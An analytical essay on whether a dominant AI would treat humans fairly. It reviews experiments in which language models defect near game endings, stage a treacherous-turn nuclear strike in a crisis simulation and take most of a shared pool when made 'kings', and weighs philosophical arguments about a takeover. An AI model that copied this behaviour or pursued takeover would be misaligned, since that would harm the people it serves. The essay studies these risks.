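Even a norm that did not depend on expectations would protect only those it applied to. An AI might come to value fairness for its own sake, but only towards other AIs or people whose help it had needed. This norm could survive a takeover intact and still exclude most of humanity, as could any norms that an AI's copies might develop among themselves.

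## How do present AI systems behave in one-off and unequal games?

Researchers can test whether a language model's good behaviour depends on the other side's power by changing the rules of a game and checking whether the model behaves differently. In a typical experiment, the researcher describes a game in text, the model replies with a move, and a program calculates the points. Researchers can vary how likely another round is, whether the players know which round is the last, and whether the weaker side can respond.

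### When another round becomes unlikely

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) describes some of the first experiments of this kind. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) reports that in early work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models could be unforgiving and punished defections quickly, yet cooperated more often than people do. The models were less good at working out an opponent's strategy from its past moves.

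These results don't show whether the models cooperated because they expected more rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) by varying the chance that a match would end after each round. They entered two language models in tournaments against ten fixed strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The prompt gave the chance of the match ending and told the model to maximise its total score.

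| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so the incentives favour defection in the last row. Gemini followed the incentives and grew from 2 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out after two phases. The differences between their opponents in the later phases can't explain much of this gap, because matches in the last row averaged only 1.3 rounds and the models made most of their choices before seeing the other player move.

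The models also had to explain each move. In a sample from the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations mentioned the length of the match, as did 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% chance and then recommended cooperating to build trust in case the match continued. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice, but here they fit the behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models were small even by 2025 standards.

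In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played the parts of AI users, developers and regulators, either once or for ten rounds. Repetition changed the results for GPT-4o more than for Mistral Large.

### When the models know which round is the last

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt included the current round number, which made the end of the game predictable. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its choices, sometimes even after the other player had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.8%, typically cooperating through round 9 and defecting in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 1.5%.

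Only GPT-5 Nano came close to defecting from the start, the strategy derived by backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro behaved more like the rational player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who cooperates until the end is near. Its good record over the first nine rounds would also be the most misleading of the three.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that GPT-5 Nano is unusual. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. But cooperation may still depend on the prospect of future rounds. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models whose choices jointly set a price gradually built up trust, but it collapsed near the end of the game. They also switched abruptly to selfish play when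 one of them valued what was at stake much more than the other did.

### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Most of these games offer only two moves, and neither can permanently defeat the other player. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models many more options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Either side could win outright before the time limit. Twelve games had a deadline in the story, and the other nine had none but stopped after 40 turns.

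GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, although the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions. GPT-5.2's most extreme action in each game had a median score of 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

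In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign against an opponent that expected it to hold back. GPT-5.2 was in a weak position and about to lose, so although the attack resembled Bostrom's treacherous turn, it was acting more like a desperate state than like one that had become strong enough to strike safely. A rule that simulated accidents then turned the campaign into all-out war, as it did in another of GPT-5.2's games. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

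The deadlines were part of the crisis stories, so the stories' other details may explain some of the difference. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across stories to suggest that time pressure mattered. With or without a deadline, the models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, however badly they were doing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

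Both sides in these games could retaliate, so the games are evidence about how rivals behave, not about how a dominant agent treats those it dominates. But they show that a model's behaviour during a long contest may be a poor guide to its behaviour near the end.

### Cooperation with new partners

Tonini and Galke tested whether repeated dealings and group competition work better together in language models, as Efferson and colleagues had found in evolutionary models. They set up tournaments with six players, all running on the same small model, and let players leave a match early. In one version, everyone played everyone else. In another, the players formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the third, they formed teams but also played their teammates. They ran each version five times per model.

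| | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito 14B, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined the two mechanisms, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it was also the worst at answering questions about the rules and the state of the game.

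The instructions could explain much of this result. In the combined version, the prompt told players to aim for the highest group and personal scores. A teammate's points count towards the group score, so cooperating with a teammate always raises it, just as cooperation between copies of an AI serves a goal they share. Players never met teammates in the version with only group competition, and the version with only repeated play had no teams. The models may therefore have been following their instructions rather than developing a norm.

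Tonini and Galke describe the first-round figures as one-shot cooperation because the prompt hid the new partner's identity. But the match could continue after the first round, so the players still had possible future rounds to consider. In the combined version, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, so an unknown partner had a 40% chance of being a teammate. The higher first-round cooperation could reflect this chance rather than goodwill towards strangers.

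### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model is generous only out of habit, this reasoning could reveal that generosity earns it nothing. Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four companies with versions that reason at length in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, running each game 100 times per model.

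In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Each player ends up with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, that player ends up with nothing and the other with 300. They also ran a dictator game with 100 points.

| Model, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given in the dictator game |
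|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 49% and 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary and extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 41% and 32% |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude hardly changed in the prisoner's dilemma, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated there even without reasoning. The two models in a pair may also differ in ways other than reasoning, because their developers trained them separately or trained one further. Li and Shirado therefore tested GPT-4o alone in a public goods game, in which four players could each contribute 100 points to a fund that doubled the points and shared them equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to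 reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced its contributions by more than half.

Reasoning had less effect on giving in the dictator game, where the other side has no power. Even the least generous reasoning model gave 28% on average, which is about what people give. If reasoning just made models selfish, giving should have fallen close to zero, since keeping everything obviously earns the most. Perhaps reasoning leads a model towards the textbook answer for each game. Textbooks present defection as the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, while much of the writing on dictator games describes how people share.

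The models were also told in their prompts that future interaction was uncertain, so these games were not strictly one-shot. A model might have cooperated in case it met the same partner again, as the agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations did.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds without telling them how long it would last. Groups of GPT-4o kept contributing almost all the time, but groups of o1 contributed only about 20% of the time, so the chance to meet again was not enough to make o1 cooperate. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

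Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment, which helps maintain norms. When models saw one player take points from another and could pay to punish the thief, GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and the reasoning model o1 did so 59% of the time. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often than the ordinary versions. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games in which players could choose whether to have punishment. According to Borah's summary of their 2025 results in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), reasoning models tended to avoid paying for punishment and to contribute less.

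### When the other side cannot respond

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, in the dictator game. For each setting, they used ten neutral wordings of the question and asked each one ten times.

Most models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 was more inclined to keep the larger share. The amounts often changed for reasons unrelated to fairness, which seems to make the results less encouraging for anyone who might one day depend on an AI's generosity. Gemini gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". General instructions that companies had written for their own chatbots made several models more generous. DeepSeek and Claude were more stable and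 stayed close to an equal split throughout.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced something like sadness in several models before a dictator game with stakes of $5 to $15. Models that reasoned before answering gave more than they did in a neutral state, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

In all these versions, the model could only give. People give less when they can also take, so an experiment in which the stronger player can take what others need would be closer to the case of a dominant agent.

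### Bosses and kings

Borah's May 2026 experiment varies power directly. Four copies of the same model share a $120 pool for up to 12 rounds. Each player can take up to $30 per round. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. A player scores one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

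In the first version, the four players are equals. In the second, one of them is a boss, who moves last and sees what the others took. In the third, the last player is a king, who can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about how much is in the pool. The others can't punish the boss or the king, but they move first and could take much of the pool.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table covers six of them and shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The last column is the average share of the remaining pool that the king took in the third version.

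| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie | Share taken by the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. Gemini 3.1 Flash was one exception. Its kings took only 15% of the remaining pool on average, and the pool always survived when the king could lie.

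Borah concludes that the cooperation of present models is fragile and doesn't extend to unequal settings. But a selfish king who planned ahead would not have emptied the pool early. Suppose the other three players take $9 each, leaving $93. A king who takes all of it in the first round scores 31 points and then gets nothing. If he takes $33 instead, he scores 26 points and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If he did this every round through round 11 and took everything in round 12, he would score 317 points in total.

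The kings that emptied the pool at once therefore harmed their own interests as well as the others'. In a separate test, all six models in the table chose a sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92% of the time, so they could identify the better policy when asked directly, but they didn't follow it as kings.

The behavior of the more successful kings is not clear evidence of a norm, either. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that lasted to the end, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the twelfth and last. Olson's theory would predict this of a ruler who knows when his reign will end.

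The survival figures are also only a rough measure of how a king behaves, because they depend partly on the other players' choices. If the others take $45 between them, the pool will shrink even if the king takes only a quarter of the rest. Still, pools generally collapsed sooner for models whose kings took larger shares.

Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played in groups of four. Kings played by GPT-4o behaved most like the human kings, while kings played by smaller models took three to four times as much. Some models showed much less restraint than the people did, even though the human kings played only once and so had less reason to hold back for the sake of later rounds.

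### Learning agents that could remove each other

Language models learn from human writing, so it is hard to tell which of their habits come from incentives. Agents that learn a game from scratch avoid this problem. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of such agents in a game called Gathering, where they collected apples that grew back. Either agent could fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the target for a set time. Firing earned no reward by itself, but removing the other agent left the shooter alone with the apples.

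The agents learned to fire rarely when apples were plentiful. They fired more often when apples were scarce and a removed agent stayed away for longer. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. None of the agents had been trained on text about war or game theory, so the incentives and the learning process must have produced the aggression.

Removal had a different effect in a later DeepMind study from 2017, by Julien Perolat and colleagues. Twelve agents shared a stock of apples and at first harvested too much. Once they learned to remove one another, fewer were harvesting at any time and the stock recovered. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues found that giving some agents a dislike of unequal rewards helped groups cooperate. This restraint came from what the researchers had made the agents value, not from the rules of the game alone.

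Removal in these games was temporary, and each agent could remove the others. The games show that agents can learn to disable rivals when doing so benefits them, but not how an agent would treat others once they could no longer threaten it.

### Copied habits or responses to incentives?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may recognise the game and repeat what people have written about it. Researchers try to prevent this by disguising the moves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the colours blue and yellow, and Tonini and Galke used "action a" and "action b". But the payoffs keep the same structure, which a capable model could easily identify. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, partly because the training data might have covered how to play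 a repeated public goods game.

The experimenters' choices also affect the results. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their scores, so a model that defected may just have been following that instruction. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program counts an unreadable answer as a defection if a second attempt also fails. A model that often broke the answer format would therefore look less cooperative than it was.

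The stakes are also fictional. A person who gives away half of $10 has $5 less to spend, but a model that offers half loses nothing it could use. Its offer may show only what it has learned to say about sharing. The model may also respond to signs that it is being tested by giving the answer the researchers seem to want.

Seeing what changes a model's behaviour can help separate habits from incentives. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated when another round was likely and defected when it wasn't, so its cooperation seems to have depended on incentives. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave different amounts for "BTC" and "Bitcoin", which mean the same thing, so its generosity probably depended more on patterns in text. Cooperation that depends on incentives would be more worrying for people under a dominant agent, because the incentive would disappear when they lost their power. But a habit that depends on wording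 would not be much safer.

GPT-4o mini cooperated with equals but evidently not with players it had power over, so results from a single game can be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 96% of the time even when another round was unlikely, which might suggest a norm that doesn't depend on future interaction. But as a king in Borah's game, it took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately.

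None of these experiments lets a language model permanently disable the other players and then keep earning points. Borah's kings come closest, but a king who takes everything also destroys his own future income, whereas a successful takeover would secure it. A more direct test would make seizing control the most profitable move, leave out any instruction to maximise points, and repeat the game in many wordings. A model that still held back might have a norm that doesn't depend on the other side's power, unless it had recognised the game as a test.

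## Does morality bind an agent that no one can resist?

A better experiment might show that a model holds back even when seizing control would earn it more, but not whether seizing control would be wrong. An agent can have an obligation and ignore it, just as a thief ought to return what he stole even if he never will. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what the strong owe the weak. Some of their arguments concern what a powerful agent ought to do, and others concern what would motivate it to do so.

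### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that people invented justice because they were weak, a view he wants Socrates to refute. He says the best thing for anyone is to do wrong and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. Most people can neither get away with wrongdoing nor protect themselves from it, so they agree to laws that forbid it to everyone, but on this view anyone strong enough to refuse would be mad to agree.

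Glaucon's example is Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring in a chasm opened by an earthquake. When he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up behaving the same way.

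Glaucon's claim is partly a prediction, and the evidence from people counts against it, since many players in anonymous dictator games give money away. But he also claims that a ring-wearer who never took anything would be a fool, even though others would praise him in public for fear of being wronged. Experiments can't settle whether he would be a fool. To test this second claim, Glaucon asks Socrates who is happier, a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust or an unjust man with a perfect reputation.

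Socrates spends much of the rest of the book arguing that injustice sets the parts of a person's soul against each other, so that even a successful tyrant is miserable. His argument depends on the soul having parts that can conflict. If every part of an artificial agent served the same goal, taking over might cause it no inner conflict.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), assumes that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. In the fifteenth chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he defines injustice as breaking a covenant, an agreement that relies on someone to do their part later. When each side has to trust the other, a covenant is valid only if some power can force both to keep it.

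Hobbes then answers a character he calls the Foole, who accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them counts as injustice. The Foole asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable, particularly if the gain were so great that a man no longer had to fear the power of others. One of his examples is seizing a kingdom.

Hobbes replies that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable just because it happens to turn out well. Without a common power to keep order, nobody can survive by their own strength or wits, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a society, or stay in it, only if its members misjudge him, and he can't count on that. Hobbes thinks rebellion is also unreasonable, because it will probably fail and, if it succeeds, it teaches others to rebel.

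Suppose cheating an ally gains a man 10 points and being cast out loses him 100. He should keep faith if the chance of discovery is more than 10%. If he no longer needs allies, being cast out loses him nothing, so even certain discovery gives him no reason to keep faith. A dominant agent doesn't need allies either. It may also have had good grounds to expect success, and nobody is left to follow its example, except perhaps its own copies or successors. Hobbes's reply therefore gives an agent reason to keep faith before a takeover, while failure is still likely, but not afterwards.

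Hobbes seems to have accepted this. Later in *Leviathan*, he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, and says that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Even his ordinary sovereign can't treat subjects unjustly in the strict sense, because they made their covenant with each other and not with him, though he can treat them wickedly.

Hobbes's argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* that people should acknowledge each other as equals also depends on power. Even if nature had made people unequal, he says, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. A dominant agent can impose peace without anyone's agreement, so this argument gives it no reason to acknowledge others as equals.

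Hobbes also describes a just man, who keeps his word because he would scorn to owe his comfort to fraud, not because it benefits him. Such a man might well keep his promises even after taking power. But Hobbes thinks this character is rare, and his reply to the Foole gives no one else a reason to imitate it.

### Hume's weak creatures and sensible knave

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us suffer for mistreating them. He thinks that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing except by our permission, and our kindness would be their only protection.

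Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promising, which he thinks exist only because they are useful to society. If one side can take whatever it wants with no bad consequences, such rules have no use. Zagorac calls the passage controversial and links it to the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power (*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*). Hume then imagines people who could each survive and reproduce alone, and says that such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A self-sufficient singleton would be in much the same situation.

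Among real cases, Hume says that people stand in this relation to animals, but that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine they stood in it to Native Americans, and abandoned both justice and humanity. In many countries, men had enough combined force to deny women all property, yet Hume says that women could usually break up this alliance and win a share of the rights. So the strong may overestimate their superiority, and the gentleness that Hume thinks they still owe the weak may disappear along with justice.

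In the *Conclusion* to the same book, Hume claims that everyone has at least a little benevolence. It might be too weak to move a finger, but it makes us prefer what helps people to what harms them when everything else is equal. This resembles Paul Christiano's suggestion that an AI might care about people very slightly. But everything else is not equal if people live on land the AI could use. Hume is also describing human nature, so his claim gives no assurance about an artificial agent.

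Hume comes closer to the problem of incentives when he discusses the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but cheats whenever he can gain by it without noticeably harming society. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. He thinks someone whose heart doesn't rebel at cheating this way has lost a considerable motive for virtue. Honest people, he says, value their peace of mind and integrity, and they often see knaves who meant to cheat only in moderation give in to temptation and get caught. He adds that even a knave who is never caught has traded his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

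The risk of being caught is the only part of this answer that could restrain an agent regardless of its character, and a dominant agent doesn't face that risk. The other parts would appeal only to someone who already minded being dishonest.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to answer the Foole and the knave without assuming any moral feeling. Moore writes in *Gauthier's contractarian morality* that Gauthier's central aim is to derive morality from the choices of rational agents who care only about their own interests. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that serves it best. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and defects against everyone else.

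Gauthier assumes that people can judge each other's dispositions fairly well but not perfectly. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in a population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives and exploits one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q points from each meeting, and a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 4rq. Being constrained is therefore better if

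p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 1.8 points and a straightforward one 1.4. If deception becomes easier and q rises to 0.5, they expect 1.65 and 2, so constraint no longer pays. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than 6.5 times q, because there are fewer trustworthy partners to find. (Programs that can read each other's code avoid the problem, since they can make q zero.)

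The calculation assumes that an agent without an agreement gets only 1 point, but a stronger agent may get more by force. The table shows how the requirement changes as this payoff rises, if half the population is constrained and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Points the agent gets without an agreement | How many times larger than q must p be? |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 or more | no ratio is enough |

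At 3 points, the agent gains nothing from an agreement, however well it can recognise honest partners. A dominant agent could therefore be a sincere constrained maximiser and still take everything, because a constrained maximiser is only disposed to keep agreements that it had some reason to make.

Gauthier argues that agreements shouldn't simply reflect who can coerce whom. In one of his stories, masters free their slaves in return for a promise to serve them willingly. Once the masters have given up their whips, the former slaves see no reason to keep a promise that only coercion made attractive. Masters who want willing service should therefore offer fair terms. But a dominant agent may not need anyone's willing service, and it could return to coercion at any time.

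### Would it keep a promise made earlier?

A constrained maximiser that made a bargain while it was weak should keep the bargain after a takeover, since Gauthier accepts that the disposition can require an agent to do things that leave it worse off. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asks how that could be rational. Suppose two players move in turn. Once the first player has cooperated, the second has nothing more to gain from its trustworthy disposition. By the reasoning that recommended acquiring the disposition, the second player should now get rid of it and defect.

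Gauthier could answer that the disposition has to be permanent, because nobody would trust an agent that could drop it. MacIntosh replies that this gives the agent a reason to want a permanent disposition, but does not make acting on it rational. If the disposition is like a reflex or a compulsion, the agent has rationally arranged to behave irrationally later.

MacIntosh prefers another interpretation, in which the agent acquires a new preference for cooperating with those who share it. If the agent values honouring an agreement in itself at more than 2 points, it will prefer doing so to defecting, because 3 plus that value is more than 5. Honouring the agreement is then voluntary and rational, but it no longer restrains the agent from doing what it most wants.

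An AI that could change itself might remove a compulsion or a crude rule left over from training, but not a preference it still held. However, a takeover brings far more than 2 extra points, so the preference would have to be very strong. It would also have to apply to people after the takeover, when they might no longer be useful to the AI. A preference for keeping faith with anyone who could keep faith in return might still cover them, but one for keeping faith with useful partners might not.

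Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but concludes that it arguably applies only to a single rational agent joining a population that follows simple rules. If the others also choose their dispositions strategically, the calculation no longer shows that constraint is the rational choice.

### Is mutual advantage really justice?

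Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out those who have nothing to offer, including animals and people born with severe disabilities. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that this is a reason to reject the theory. He thought people have rights because of what they are, not what they can contribute. He also pointed out that who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. Someone who can't read may be a valuable farmhand in one economy and unemployable in another. If only contributors have rights, people excluded by a new arrangement have no standing to complain about it.

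Buchanan's point applies to a dominant AI, which could redesign the economy so that people had no useful part in it. Under a theory of mutual advantage, it would then owe them nothing, even though it had made them useless.

Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people usually think justice matters most where power is most unequal, so a theory in which justice disappears at that point seems to be about something other than justice. Barry also thought that agreements based on bargaining power are unstable, because whoever becomes stronger has reason to reopen them. Powell's rising state has the same reason to demand better terms.

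A defender of Gauthier could reply that he was trying to show what self-interested agents have reason to accept, and that calling the result unjust doesn't give them any further reason. Gauthier may be right about how far self-interest can support restraint, and Buchanan and Barry may also be right that obligations extend further.

### Obligations that do not depend on power

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) also describes morality in terms of agreement, but bargaining power has no role in it. Roughly, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone held at gunpoint can't refuse to hand over his wallet, but he can reasonably reject a principle that permits armed robbery. Similarly, people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the strongest agent to take everything, because they would lose their lives or freedom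 under it. Being unable to stop the agent would not weaken their objection.

Scanlon thinks moral people are moved by wanting to be able to justify their actions to others. He regards someone who doesn't care about this as missing something important, but not necessarily as irrational. His theory therefore implies that a dominant agent would have obligations to people, but it doesn't imply that the agent would care.

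Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Immanuel Kant, makes a more ambitious argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A person who can step back from a desire has to ask whether it is a good reason to act. People answer by appealing to some conception of themselves, such as parent or citizen. Korsgaard argues that these roles wouldn't matter to someone who didn't also value their own humanity, meaning their nature as a being that needs reasons. Because reasons can be shared, as the meanings of words can, she thinks nobody can consistently value humanity in themselves and treat it as worthless in others.

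Critics often accept that people must value their own capacity to choose, but reject the final step. An agent might understand that your plans give you a reason to act without thinking that they give it one. David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if certain standards are part of being an agent, someone could still ask why they should care about being an agent rather than something slightly different. A goal-maximising AI might not even begin the reflection that Korsgaard starts from, if it considers only which action best serves its goal and never whether the goal is worth pursuing.

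### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that others have rights, or else contradict themselves. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, summarises the main steps, each from the agent's own point of view:

1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard the purpose as good, by whatever standard I use.
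3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a right to them.
6. Other agents with purposes have a right to theirs.
7. Every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth concluded that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect as well as their own, which he called the principle of generic consistency. It also covers "prospective" agents, so a prisoner who can't currently act on his purposes still has rights. Gewirth doesn't mention power in the argument or assume that the agent has any moral beliefs.

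Many critics think Alan Gewirth's argument fails when it moves from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1981 that claiming a need is very different from claiming a right. Each chess player needs to keep his own king safe and knows his opponent needs the same, but neither concludes that he has a duty to spare the other's king.

Gewirth answers that an agent who denies having a right to freedom must accept that others may take that freedom away, which is inconsistent with regarding freedom as something it must have. But the agent could say that others would do nothing wrong by interfering, and still do everything it could to stop them. A dominant agent is especially well placed to say this, because it can protect its freedom without relying on others to hold back.

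Other critics object to the argument as a whole. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that it reduces evil to a logical error, and Kai Nielsen's view that it must be wrong somewhere and the task is to find out where. But being sure that an argument contains a mistake is not enough to refute it, and Kornai wants logicians to check the proof.

### Could a proof restrain an AI?

Kornai proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer can verify. No intelligence, however great, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai argues that Gewirth's principle, if it were a theorem, would likewise bind every AI able to reason about its own actions, whatever its goals. He sets a target of no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, which he thinks physical safeguards can never meet. Even published mathematics falls far short of that target, so he wants a short, simple proof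 that many people can check.

In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of Gewirth's argument in a proof-checking program. Such a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that an agent has to accept those premises, which critics such as MacIntyre dispute.

The comparison with geometry also has a flaw. An agent can't square a circle even if it ignores the theorem that rules this out, but it can ignore Gewirth's principle and kill people, and at most it would be acting inconsistently. Kornai recognises this problem, which he takes from Robert Nozick. A philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational, and someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can carry on as before. Kornai describes the pain of self-contradiction as fairly mild and observes that people live with it all the time.

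Kornai's solution relies on more intelligent AIs, which understand the argument better, to restrain those that ignore it. He also hopes for a further theorem showing that any AI that reasons well enough to compete must accept the principle, which would give AIs that respect it an evolutionary advantage. He says the principle would cover singletons too. But a singleton has no stronger AI to restrain it and no competitors to outdo it, so only its own dislike of inconsistency could hold it back.

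Even a strictly consistent AI might not apply the principle to people. Kornai fears that it might decide people fall short of being agents and disregard their purposes, as we mostly do with goldfish. He suggests building in an ability to recognise them, or finding a proof that an AI should assume that anything which looks and acts like an agent is one. He adds that agents powerful enough to demand their rights can't be denied recognition, but this doesn't help those who have lost their power.

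In slides from 2025, Kornai instead proposes that an agent, to be recognized, declares that it can set its own goals, and by doing so it submits to Gewirth's principle. People could certainly make this declaration, but it is less clear why an AI that wanted to avoid obligations would.

### Would a more intelligent agent care?

Even if Scanlon, Korsgaard or Gewirth is right and a dominant agent would do wrong by taking everything, it might know this and do it anyway. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, first published in 2012, is about this possibility. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes his claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any ultimate objective. One piece of evidence is that some exceptionally intelligent people have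 held ethical views that seem to owe little to their intelligence.

The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. It doesn't predict that AIs will have bad ones, since a superintelligence could also be devoted to people's welfare. The thesis is also compatible with the existence of moral truths and with a superintelligence having obligations.

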